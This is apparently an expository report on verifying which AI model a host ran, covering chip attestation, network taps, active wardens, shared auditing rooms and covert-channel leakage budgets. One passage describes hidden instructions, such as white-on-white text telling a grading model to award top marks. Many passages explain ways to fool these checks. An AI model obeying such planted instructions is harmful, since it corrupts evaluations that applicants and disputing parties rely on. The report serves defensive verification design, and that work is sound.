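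Bicakci's own design is for a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant proposals. The agency hides the model and scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but applicants want evidence that the agency used the declared model on what they submitted. Before the competition, the agency publishes signed hashes of the approved model, rules, instructions and software. The protected area signs a bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output, plus the measurement and a trusted timestamp. An appeals body can check the bundle without seeing the weights.

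The cleaning step guards against hidden instructions, which attestation doesn't detect. An applicant could hide an instruction to award top marks in white text on a white page. The right model would still process the right file, so every signature would be valid. In the contract dispute, A could hide an instruction to raise the damages in its records, which B never sees. Bicakci's software removes such text and reports what it found, though new ways of hiding instructions may get past it.

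Because this software runs outside the protected area, the agency could also use the cleaning step to delete a paragraph it disliked. The auditor therefore has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare hashes. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. The design is a proposal, with no trial or measured costs. Bicakci stresses that even if it works as intended, it can't show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

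### What changed after start-up

A measurement taken at start-up doesn't reflect later changes. The Trusted Model Environment hashes its weights once and reuses that hash for every later answer. If H exploits a flaw in the approved program by sending a specially prepared request, H might then swap the weights in memory while later signatures still carry the hash of the originals. If the program holds several models, H might instead redirect A's and B's questions to the one that is cheapest to run.

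*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system meant to close this gap. EVOLVE produces a proof of execution, which is evidence that a requested operation ran and that nothing else influenced its output. Before the service starts, a tool rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory, and every jump whose destination is decided while the program runs, passes through a monitor. The only exceptions are the monitor's own writes and writes to temporary storage kept apart from the protected data.

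The monitor runs in the low-level software that starts the protected area. When a question arrives, the monitor records which model should answer and sets a flag to 1. If another model's code tries to write to the output, the flag changes to 0 and the answer no longer has a valid proof. At the end, the chip signs the input, output and flag together. B could then check both that H had loaded the model B asked for in the morning and that this model had produced the answer.

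The monitoring multiplied the average time per request by 1.07 for decision trees and by 2.13 for small neural networks. Both programs are much smaller than a large language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the monitoring would slow one down. EVOLVE also relies on the chip to isolate the protected area and sign correctly, so it addresses software faults but not hardware faults. A signature from one protected area also doesn't show what H is running alongside it on the machine.

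### Whom everyone must now trust

Attestation requires A and B to trust the chip maker instead of H's software. The maker designs the circuits and writes the low-level code that takes the measurement, so a flaw or hidden function in either could defeat every later check. Anyone who obtained one of the maker's valid signing keys could sign false statements on an ordinary computer, and A's and B's software would accept them. A and B must also trust the supply chain, because someone could alter a chip between its design and its arrival at H's building. When a service combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, they have to trust both makers.

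The physical site is a particular problem because the host, the party under suspicion, usually controls it. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and the Trusted Model Environment excludes attacks that infer secrets from a chip's observable behaviour. Physical attacks on chips of this kind have succeeded.

A successful forgery would also be hard to notice. Recomputing a sample can expose a false answer, but an attestation forged with a working key passes every check, so checking a thousand of them is no more likely to expose the host than checking one. The chance of detection could therefore be close to zero, and little would deter a covert adversary.

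For rival states, the maker's nationality is itself an obstacle. Intel and Nvidia are American companies, and Chinese officials would have to believe that neither had helped the US government. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Bicakci suggests using chips from several makers for high-stakes decisions. This makes a false answer easier to catch, but it also adds chips that could leak secrets. Suppose H runs the job on one chip that A trusts and another that B trusts. Each side can rely on the answer from its own chip, provided that honest runs agree. But B's records must also go into the chip that only A trusts, and if that chip leaks, B's own chip can't protect them.

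### Sealed boxes, open processors and inspected factories

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard for hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify nuclear agreements. A tamper-evident enclosure may not keep an attacker out, but it shows afterwards that someone got in. That works against a covert adversary, because opening the enclosure exposes the adversary. It helps much less against theft, because a broken seal is only evidence that the weights may have been stolen and can't recover them. Someone both sides trust, or an inspector from each side, must also be able to examine the seal.

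FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) adds a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor controls all instructions and data going to or from the AI chip. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the processor on published security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which rivals could study line by line. Both sides could then focus their inspection on this processor instead of the whole AI chip.

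The arrangement also creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much routing all of the AI chip's traffic through the processor would slow the system. According to Ansari, the on-chip metering that FlexHEG was proposed for still needs research. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would then take four more years to come into wide enough use.

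A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so rivals would also need a way to verify manufacture. They could choose finished chips at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the design. Examining 300 chips would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if one in 100 had been altered, but only a 3 per cent chance if a saboteur had altered a single chip in a batch of 10,000. Because this inspection destroys the chips, no chip in service has been examined. Letting the two sides choose at random where each remaining chip goes would at least make it harder to steer an altered one to an important job.

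In the nuclear precedent that Cankaya cites, both sides trusted only extremely simple chips, which is a reason for caution about all three replies. Nvidia's H100, the GPU used in the Trusted Model Environment, has 80 billion transistors. Ansari also reviews a proposal for much smaller security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would be far easier to inspect. But those blocks only count down a permitted amount of computing, so A and B couldn't use them to check which model estimated the damages.

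The comparison with warhead inspection isn't conclusive, because a guarantee processor need not do the AI chip's arithmetic and so could be much simpler than an H100, and because AI has a commercial market that warhead inspection never had. Gloria Z argues that companies already have financial reasons to solve many of verification's problems, because they want to sell private AI services, but also considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. Rival states would need a chip maker to prove its own honesty to a foreign government that suspects it. Commercial demand gives the chip maker much less reason to do that, because customers mainly want protection from the company running the servers.

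### Where attestation is enough

Attestation is best suited to cloud services. A customer who worries that the host will substitute a cheaper model usually has no reason to distrust the chip maker, which would endanger its whole business by helping a host deceive customers. The customer should still ask for evidence from both the GPU and the central processor, and for receipts tied to individual answers.

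Attestation by current chips can also support many private audits, particularly when the developer runs the tests on its own machines. The weights then never leave the developer's building, and the main secret at risk is the auditor's test set. If the tests leak, the auditor can write new ones with some effort. But new tests can't undo a leak of classified material, so attestation by current chips is too weak for tests that contain it.

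In the contract dispute, A and B could reasonably accept attestation, since neither has much reason to think that Intel or Nvidia would forge signatures over four million dollars. H is the greater risk, because it has the chips in its building and might take a bribe. A and B could ask for a machine in a locked room, with seals that both companies inspect before and after the run. They would also have to screen the records for hidden instructions, since a signature can be valid even when the records contain them.

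Rival states cannot base an agreement on attestation by today's chips. They could still use attestation to make cheating harder, as long as they didn't rely on it alone to protect any secret or reach any verdict. Their main evidence would have to come from equipment that each side can build or choose for itself, starting with devices that record what enters and leaves the host's machines.

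## Recording everything that enters and leaves the host's machines

Random checks of H's own list can't find work that H left off it. For example, H could secretly analyse B's records and send the result to A. B could then recompute every listed answer without finding anything wrong.

A network tap gives B an independent record by copying the traffic on a link and hashing it. If every link between H's machines and the outside world has a tap, the secret result must pass through one on its way to A, and the tap will hash it. B's verifier can later challenge that hash like any other. H must then produce the data and show which declared job it came from, which H can't do because no declared job produced it.

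A challenge exposes secret data only if it picks a hash that covers that data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* allows about 250 bytes for each word fragment a model sends out, most of it packaging. At 1,000 fragments per answer, H's million answers come to 250 gigabytes a day. 3,000 random challenges would almost certainly catch a secret result of 1 gigabyte, but would have only an 11 per cent chance of catching one of 10 megabytes. Taps therefore work best against cheating that moves a lot of data, such as running a secret service for other customers.

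### Where to put the taps

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside the data centre east-west. There is much less north-south traffic than east-west. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs answering questions at full capacity send out less than 1 gigabit per second, and that a site with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 gigabits per second. These figures count only the answers, and Cankaya had no measurements of what else crosses a real boundary.

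The cost estimate therefore assumes 100 times as much traffic. Even then, the taps would need only about 150 programmable chips and 300 transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electrical signals. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for a site of that size. The $885,000 doesn't include guards, enclosures or anything else needed to stop H from bypassing the taps.

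East-west taps would help detect hidden work that never leaves the site, but they are harder to build. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent to the site's cost. Tapping the optical links between AI chips would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and those taps could record only random samples. Many links within a rack are copper, and tapping them would probably require help from the networking hardware's manufacturers.

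The boundary can be smaller than the whole building. For ordinary model use, Cankaya suggests it could enclose as few as several hundred chips. Training needs a larger boundary or taps on the fast internal links, because many more chips exchange data with each other.

### One packet's way out

Cankaya and colleagues describe a boundary tap called the Secure Gateway Device, designed for one host and one verifier. Here the verifier belongs to B. A network splits data into packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which hold delivery information. The example below follows one packet that carries part of an answer from one of H's servers to a customer.

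Traffic on the public internet is normally encrypted. H's gateway decrypts what arrives and encrypts what leaves, and the device sits just inside the gateway, so packets reach it as plaintext. If H also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted payload and H stores the keys for later checks. H could then hide information in its choice of keys, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly.

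The packet first passes through an active warden, a component that rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. Some header fields can hold almost any value, including the sender's port number and the number from which the connection starts counting its data. The port number alone could hide about 15 bits per connection. Hashing wouldn't help, because the device hashes only payloads.

The warden sets padding to zero, but some fields can't have a fixed value. For example, an outsider who could predict a connection's starting number might be able to hijack the connection. For these fields, the warden takes the next value from a list that H and B's verifier drew in bulk beforehand by joint coin flip, so packets don't have to wait. The warden also keeps a table of original and replacement values, at roughly 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

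The gaps between packets or slight variations in the light could also carry a message. To prevent this, the warden holds packets briefly, then resends them as a fresh signal on a fixed schedule. The delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

B's hash processor then hashes the payloads in groups, whose size the parties have to agree on. Smaller groups produce more hashes to store, but larger groups require more recomputation to check. Checking a single hash of a month's traffic would require recomputing a month of work. A group can also end partway through an answer. If a group contains 150 packets with one word fragment each, and two answers are 120 and 70 fragments long, the first hash covers all of one answer and the first 30 fragments of the other. H has to record this split in its manifest to know what to produce when challenged.

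Hashing very small groups of packets would also expose the text. If each hash covered one word fragment in a predictable format, B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 fragments in the model's vocabulary and read the answers H sends to its other customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip built for fast hashing could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven fragments within a month. They conclude that hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

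Finally, the hash travels to B's verifier on its own optical fibre. The device doesn't send the time with it, because the last digits of a precise time could hide information. H and B each note when the hash arrives.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

B's hash processor handles H's customer data in plaintext, so H must be sure that the processor sends out only hashes. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives H a copy of everything the processor sends. The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them, with no electronics. H hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results with the processor's output. The traffic completely determines the correct hashes, so output that matches cannot carry a hidden message in its content.

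The processor could still signal through the timing or brightness of the light. H therefore adds its own re-timer, which converts the light to an electrical signal and sends the hashes on as new light at regular intervals. Because the re-timer could let H alter or drop a hash, a second splitter after it returns a copy to B's processor, which checks that H forwarded every hash unchanged.

| Part | What could go wrong | How the other side is protected |
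|---|---|---|
| Random number generators, one from each side | One side picks a number that carries a message | Combining it with the other side's number makes the result random |
| Active warden | It uses the wrong header values | Both sides compare its output with the values they drew |
| B's hash processor | It sends out H's secrets | H receives a copy of its output and recomputes every hash |
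| H's re-timer | It changes or withholds hashes | B's processor receives a copy of what the re-timer sent |

Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplies, and they don't need one that both trust. If B also supplies the warden, all of H's traffic passes through an opponent's machine, which might edit the answers. Cankaya suggests that H put its own splitters before and after that machine to confirm that the content comes out unchanged.

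It is less clear what should happen when a comparison fails. Since H's re-timer delays the hashes anyway, H could check them before releasing them, which would stop a leak instead of only revealing it. But H could also hold back a genuine hash and claim it was wrong. B would notice the missing hash but couldn't tell which side was at fault. Cankaya lists this as unsolved: when the two sides' processors disagree, they need an alarm channel that a hostile state couldn't tamper with.

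### What both sides must inspect and guard

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these are much easier to inspect than chips because they contain no logic and an inspector can examine the fused glass under a microscope. Cankaya recommends making the optical parts easy to swap while the system runs, so that either side can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

According to the Fiber Optic Association's guide *Optical splitter*, splitters carry light in both directions. A branch meant only for observing could therefore also send light into the line. Optical isolators prevent this by letting light through in only one direction. On the link that carries the verifier's challenges into the auditing environment, Cankaya also omits the receiver from the sending end and the laser from the receiving end, and has H watch the line for light travelling the wrong way.

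None of this works if H's machines can communicate another way. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. The verifier would install sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound emissions and transmit only an alarm. The other side might bribe or recruit the guards and inspectors, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

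Stray emissions from computers carry data slowly. Cankaya reports that radio signals from memory chips, among the fastest demonstrated, carried about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres in a laboratory and about 100 over 7 metres. At those rates, leaking one question and its answer could take minutes. Radio jamming and artificial noise would weaken such signals, and filters can block signals on the power lines. Cankaya considers it far more realistic to keep these leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Shielded rooms for classified work come closer to zero leakage, but their makers assemble and test the power filters mostly by hand, in numbers too small for large data centres.

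With taps, the parties therefore have to trust walls, cables and guards instead of a chip maker. Rival states have more experience with those, but guarding a site continuously may cost much more than the $885,000 of tap hardware. Taps also provide no information about machines at undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task.

### What could still leak

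Holding packets and releasing them on a schedule limits timing leaks but doesn't remove them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that on a 100-gigabit link with a 10-millisecond buffer, the number of packets released each time could carry about 19 bits, or roughly 1,900 bits per second. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more. To reduce both leaks, the warden would fix how many packets each connection sends per interval and the order in which connections take turns. The only remaining timing signal would be when connections open and close, which Cankaya and colleagues don't quantify.

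H also controls when its equipment appears to fail, so it could encode a small amount of information in each faked failure. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate on Meta's training of Llama 3, where 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Each could carry at most 13 bits, for a total of a little over 1 kilobit a day. The failure rate comes from training, and the researchers found no comparable data for machines that answer customers.

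The verifier can screen the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates, which would prevent H from faking many more failures than normal. If even the normal rate allows too much leakage, the warden could insert false failures that outsiders can't distinguish from real ones. This would make any message hidden in the failures harder to read, but some customers would lose answers that H had delivered correctly.

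At 1 kilobit a day, H would need about 20 million years to copy out a one-terabyte model. But a damages figure below ten million dollars fits into 24 bits, so H could leak the result of a secret analysis within a day. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a host could combine hidden computing with a very small signal, and they rely on separate checks on how H uses its chips to prevent this. H could hide much more data in the model's own answers, which the warden doesn't rewrite.

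The device also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in. Customers can write anything in a prompt, so a verifier can't tell which prompts contain secret instructions. The design relies instead on catching the results as they leave.

### What exists so far

Commercial taps already do much of the recording. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange uses 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers have a tap-based probe for court-ordered interception. These examples show that taps can work reliably at scale against people who want to hide what they are doing, but the organisation that installs such a tap trusts it, so they don't show that two opponents could share one.

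Researchers at Rice University built an active warden called NetWarden from a programmable network switch, and it handled 100-gigabit links. It was also designed for a party that trusts the device. Cankaya expects a treaty to require a version built into the circuits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know what circuit it would hold. Nobody has built such a warden yet.

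Cankaya and colleagues have tested the Secure Gateway Device only in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. They argue that specialised hardware can reach that speed, since each component has already worked at high speed elsewhere. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

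The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. If a site with 100,000 GPUs sent every word fragment in its own packet, the host would have to store 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes if the device hashed every packet separately, but only 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

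*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports hardware tests of the hashing step. The company sent traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with 32 processor cores. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were small. A cheaper network processor could not get past about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo Design doubts that one large server per link would be acceptable for a scheme that has to cover 10,000 links or more, and plans to try an FPGA next.

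The results are less encouraging for a tap that both sides check. Only keyed hashes, which require a secret key, kept up with 1,500-byte packets. Amodo Design sees this as an advantage, because H can't forge a record if only the verifier's device has the key. But then H can't recompute the hashes to check what B's processor is sending out. If H has the key, it may be able to find two records with the same hash. BLAKE3, the one ordinary cryptographic hash tested, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an FPGA costing about $4,000 could run the standard function SHA-3 at 400 gigabits per second with capacity to spare, so the FPGA test is the important one.

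### Adding a second relying party's tap

Giving both A and B a tap goes beyond the design of Cankaya and colleagues. They come close by recommending that a tap consist of several simple devices from different supply chains that check each other's hashes, but those devices all serve one verifier.

With two relying parties, H's traffic should still pass through only one warden. A second warden in the path would add delay and overwrite the header values chosen for the first. H, A and B could draw the header values in a three-way version of the coin flip, which would protect B even if H and A worked together.

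After the warden, splitters would send the same traffic to A's hash processor and B's. Each processor would have its own outgoing fibre, a re-timer supplied by H, and a splitter to check that re-timer. Each company would also have to inspect the site for itself, because traffic on a link that joined the line beyond B's splitter would bypass B's tap even if A's tap recorded it.

If both taps use the same hash function and the same packet groups, their hashes should match. A and B can compare them every day, and a mismatch would show that at least one tap was faulty or corrupted. The comparison also protects H. If A claimed its tap had recorded traffic H couldn't explain, H could cite B's record of the same moment.

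A complete second set of hardware would raise Cankaya's cost estimate to about $1.8 million, or 0.02 per cent of the cost of the large site. Adding branches leaves less light in each one. FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* gives a loss of 3 decibels each time the number of branches doubles, so each of four equal branches gets at most a quarter of the original light. The warden sends out a fresh signal and could use a stronger laser, but engineers would have to test whether every branch received enough light.

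Privacy is harder, because A's tap would receive B's records in plaintext. H checks what A's tap sends out, but B shouldn't have to depend on H for that. Another splitter could give B a copy of A's outgoing hashes to compare with its own. H's gateway is also a risk, because it decrypts B's records before they reach either tap, and H could copy them there without the taps recording it. This matters less between rival states, because the host's own side usually owns the data. In the contract dispute, B should encrypt its records with a key available only to the machines inside the tapped boundary. Both taps would then hash the encrypted records, and those machines would have to keep the key until the verifiers finished checking.

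## Where the recomputation runs and who controls it

To answer a challenge, H has to let some machine decrypt the record and rerun the computation. That machine needs the weights, the code and the companies' files in readable form, and its result determines whether H passes. Whoever controls the machine could copy the secrets or lie about the result.

### The machine and the room around it

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two physical arrangements for one host and one verifier. The host can recompute inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier can recompute inside an enclosure the host controls. The paper's third option, zero-knowledge proofs, does not require a shared room. Suppose for now that B is the only relying party and the enclosure is a locked room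 with a guard on every cable through its walls. What each side could steal or forge then depends on who built the machine and who holds the keys to the room.

If H's machine stands in B's room, H learns nothing new, because it already has the weights, code and records. B learns only what comes out through the cable. The result is the weak point because H built the machine and could make it return the claimed answer without computing anything. B's walls prevent H from sending in the answer during the test or running the job on other computers, but H could still hide the answer among the input files. To make that harder, B can admit only files whose hashes it recorded before H produced the answer, such as the weights and the incoming question. H would then have had to plan the lie before those files existed. In the conference paper's design, the verifier's equipment records commitments to encrypted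 traffic, so B could compare the hashes before admitting the files, without reading them.

H also has to worry about theft, because its weights are now in a room that B controls. B could open the machine at night or build antennas into the walls. H would need its own seals, shielding and guard.

If B's machine is in H's room, it reads all the secrets, and H's walls have to stop it from sending them out. B can rely on the computation as long as nobody has interfered with the machine. But H has custody of the machine and could tamper with it or change the result on its way out, so B needs seals, inspections and a copy of whatever H forwards. H also needs protection from B, since B's machine could report a failure that never happened.

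H also can't let B take the machine home with the weights still in its memory. Cankaya describes a way to prove that a machine's memory is clear. The tester fills the memory with random data, which leaves no space for anything else, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. H might prefer to destroy the disks, but then B couldn't examine them for tampering.

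| | H's machine in B's room | B's machine in H's room |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights, code and prompts | H; B only if it breaks into the machine or picks up stray signals | H and B's machine; B itself only if something gets past H's walls |
| Who could forge a result | H, through the machine it built | H, by tampering with the machine or its cable; B, by reporting a false failure |
| What physical control prevents | H sending in answers or using outside computers | B's machine sending out secrets |

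H would probably prefer to use its own machine, because it can contest a false accusation but can't undo a theft. B has the opposite preference, because a machine built by H gives B weaker evidence.

### What B can check on each machine

B's software, running on a machine that B trusts, can read the program. It can hash the weights, compare the hash with the licensed model's, and confirm that the code uses only those weights. It can also search the text for a forbidden use. The same access would let a faulty or malicious machine leak everything it reads.

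A machine that B doesn't trust, such as one built by H, can keep the program and data hidden from B. But B can then check only outward behaviour, such as which files went in, whether the output matches the tap's record, how large the files and output were, and how long the job took. Suppose H saved compute by answering B's question with a more coarsely rounded version of the licensed model. H's machine could load the licensed weights, report their correct hash, then round them in the same way and reproduce the same answer, so B wouldn't detect the substitution.

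Outward behaviour may be enough to verify compliance with some rules. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property that ordinary model use should have and frontier training should lack, which a verifier could check without seeing confidential information. Such a test might be enough for a treaty that banned only large training runs. In the contract dispute, however, A and B want to know which model estimated the damages, so they need machines they trust and a way to keep those machines from leaking information.

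### The auditing environment

Cankaya's auditing environment is designed for one host and one verifier. It has at least three small clusters of computers, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters sit in the host's data centre but have no connection to its network, and guards watch the room and its cables. The clusters receive the same data and do the same work, and a result leaves the environment only if their outputs match.

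To check one of H's answers, B's verifier sends the hash into the room over a one-way link, so no secrets can return along it. H sends in the matching record, the manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Optical splitters copy all of this to every cluster. Some device has to transmit the data to the splitters, and Cankaya hasn't settled how to secure that device.

Each cluster reassembles the packets into files and checks them against the hash and the manifest. It then reruns the computation and applies any rules the parties have agreed on, and the clusters compare their results. If they find no problem, the outgoing message can contain only the hashes B challenged. If a record breaks a rule, the message can identify the suspicious data by its hashes without including the data. The message leaves through a re-timer that H controls, and each side receives a copy, as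 with the hashes from the taps.

The message has to be this short because B's cluster could use any freedom in composing it to send a secret. Its choice of words in a written report could encode part of the weights. Even a list of 3,000 hashes could carry about 30,000 bits if B's cluster could choose their order. The parties should therefore fix every detail, so that only one message is correct and H's cluster can detect any departure from it.

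The room can be small because the clusters recompute only a sample. If 3,000 answers are checked a day and each is 1,000 word fragments long, each cluster has to generate 3 million fragments a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one GPU in a busy data centre produces 2,000 fragments a second, at which rate this would take about 25 minutes. Recomputation may be much less efficient, but two GPUs could keep up even if it were 100 times slower. Memory is more of a constraint, because holding a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Cankaya thinks the whole environment might fit into three server racks.

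Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from warheads with jointly developed software on simple hardware, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. TRIS, a similar system, uses custom hardware for one comparison. Both are good precedents for releasing a minimal answer but weaker ones for the computing, because an auditing environment has to run large models and accept new checking software, which gives an attacker far more to exploit.

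### Instructing and executing devices

Even if B chooses its own cluster, it probably can't verify every circuit in a fast AI chip. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into two parts. A small device called the instructor handles the tasks that security depends on, such as comparing bits, reading file headers and checking that both sides have signed a program. It could be an FPGA with a circuit simple enough for B to prove correct. The instructor sends the heavy computation to an executor, which can be an ordinary AI server that B doesn't trust.

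The instructor has both the inputs and the output that H claims, but it withholds the claimed output from the executor. Suppose H has bribed someone to sabotage the chips in B's executor. If the executor received the claimed output, it could return that output, and B's instructor would find a match. Without it, the executor has to compute the output from the inputs.

This works only if the answer is hard to guess. A sabotaged executor would guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time without running the model. B can avoid this by comparing the full text of the answer or some of the model's activations, which have too many possible values to guess. Cankaya's example compares activations.

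Withholding the claimed answer from the executor doesn't stop every form of collusion with H. H supplies the record, so it could hide the answer in an unused field of a file. The instructor should therefore pass on only the data the computation needs, after checking them against the earlier commitments. A sabotaged executor could also reproduce H's false answer without receiving it, by making the same substitution as H. For example, if H ran a coarsely rounded version of the model, the executor could round the weights in the same way.

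One defence is for the instructor itself to repeat a small, random part of the arithmetic. TrustGuard, a system Cankaya cites, does something similar for ordinary processors. A small device called a sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases results only if they are correct. A prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that its designers could hope to verify it formally. But TrustGuard relies on one sentry that everyone trusts, and it wasn't designed for the volume of arithmetic in a large language model.

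The split also lets B use the same model of chip as H without trusting it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using taps like those at the data centre's boundary to control what such a machine can send and receive. A chip that H supplied could then do the heavy computation, while B's instructor decided what it received and checked what it returned.

### Why the clusters must differ

Comparing results exposes a sabotaged cluster only if the others don't fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that H has sabotaged the chips in any one cluster. The chance that H has sabotaged both B's cluster and the third party's is about 1 in 10,000 if their chips are unrelated, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if the chips come from the same batch. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances and two supply chains are never fully independent.

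Shared software creates the same problem, because one specially prepared file could exploit the same bug in every cluster. Cankaya cites N-Variant Systems, which runs differently constructed versions of a program and releases a result only when they agree. An attacker then needs one input that defeats all the versions at once. There is less evidence for using different hardware. The SAFER PATH project proposed placing many untrusted processors under a small trusted device, and relied on using different kinds of processor for security. However, its prototype had 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it didn't test a mix of processors.

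The clusters must also differ to protect H's secrets. If B has corrupted only its own cluster, H's cluster will disagree with any message that contains a hidden secret. But if B has corrupted both, they can agree on a message that leaks H's weights, so H needs to get its cluster from suppliers that B can't influence.

Few companies make fast AI chips, so it may be hard to find executors that are different enough. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the exact results of several Nvidia GPUs in software on an ordinary processor, which suggests that results from different kinds of machine can be compared exactly. One side could use GPUs and the other processors from another maker. The software is an early version not optimised for speed, so the side using it might have to check fewer records.

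### How long a secret takes to leak

Cankaya thinks a limit of a few kilobits per second is realistic for stray signals from a large data centre. That would protect the weights in the auditing environment but little else. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 kilobit per second would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. At the same rate, copying a customer's prompt would take seconds, and copying a description of a new training method, which might be worth as much to a competitor as the weights, would take minutes.

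| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damages figure below $10 million | 24 | 0.02 seconds | 24 days |
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.3 seconds | 8 months |
| A prompt of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 8 seconds | 22 years |
| A ten-page description of a training method | 240,000 | 4 minutes | 660 years |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 250 years | 22 billion years |

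The text sizes assume 8 bits per character, and compression would shorten those times. The 250 years can be misleading, because if B already has an encrypted copy of the weights, its machine needs to leak only the encryption key. That is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data shouldn't leave the host's site even in encrypted form.

Three racks are easier to protect than a whole data centre, so the auditing environment can have stronger shielding and closer guarding. But Cankaya still lists basic questions about it as open, including how to power it securely, since power lines can carry signals. If a host with many data centres has an auditing environment at each site, no secrets have to travel between sites, but guards have more rooms to protect. Sharing fewer environments reduces the guarding, but the host then needs a secure way to move its most sensitive data between sites.

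### One bit for each fault

B's cluster could also leak information by faking a malfunction. Suppose its software inspects H's model and returns a deliberately wrong result if the model has more than a trillion parameters. The clusters would then disagree, so no message would leave, and B would learn from the missing message that the model is that large. Cankaya, drawing on earlier work by Yen and Joye, counts each such fault as one bit of leakage and wants the parties to set a budget in advance and investigate if B's cluster exceeds it. Cankaya doesn't suggest a number for the budget or say how much leakage from faults and retries would be acceptable.

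The budget has to account for which checks fail as well as how many. If the room released a separate result for each of the 3,000 daily checks, B could see which ones were missing. There are about 4.5 billion ways to choose three checks out of 3,000, so three well-placed faults could carry about 32 bits, which is more than enough to encode the damages figure.

The parties could reduce this by combining the day's checks into one message and releasing it at a fixed time if every cluster agreed. Otherwise, B would learn only that at least one check had gone wrong, which is a single bit. But one accidental malfunction would delay the whole day's results. Each retry would also give B's cluster another chance to fail on purpose, so retries should count towards the budget.

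### Recomputing on an attested chip

Attestation allows recomputation with less equipment. Cankaya and colleagues cite a design in Tlaie Boria's *Securing Deep Frontier AI Evaluations* (2026), from the Brussels organisation Pour Demain. The host reruns challenged computations under attestation, in a facility with controls on what leaves it. This resembles putting H's machine in B's room, except that the chip's signed statement would let B check more than outward behaviour without reading the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that H would then need the chip maker's help to fake a result.

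The room would still need protection against physical attacks on the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, mentions recent work that links a chip's attestation to evidence that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre. This could stop H from moving the job to a chip it had opened up in a laboratory. But if H owns the data centre, someone else has to vouch for its security.

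### Two relying parties and a separate host

Cankaya's three clusters come close to what A and B need, although the design assumes one host and one verifier. It could be extended to the contract dispute if H, A and B each supplied a cluster. A and B would each rely on their own cluster to catch a false answer. H's cluster would protect H from a false accusation and check the outgoing message for leaks.

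The two cases differ mainly in who owns the secrets. Between two rival states, the host's side owns almost everything that enters the room, so it has a strong reason to guard it well. In the contract dispute, A's cluster would read B's files, B's cluster would read A's, and both would read the developer's weights. Because these secrets aren't H's, H might guard the room carelessly or take a bribe from A to let B's files out. A, B and the developer would therefore each have to inspect the room and receive their own copy of every outgoing message. The developer would also have to let H load its weights onto machines chosen by H's customers.

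The clusters will also need the key to B's encrypted records, and H must not be able to read the key in transit.

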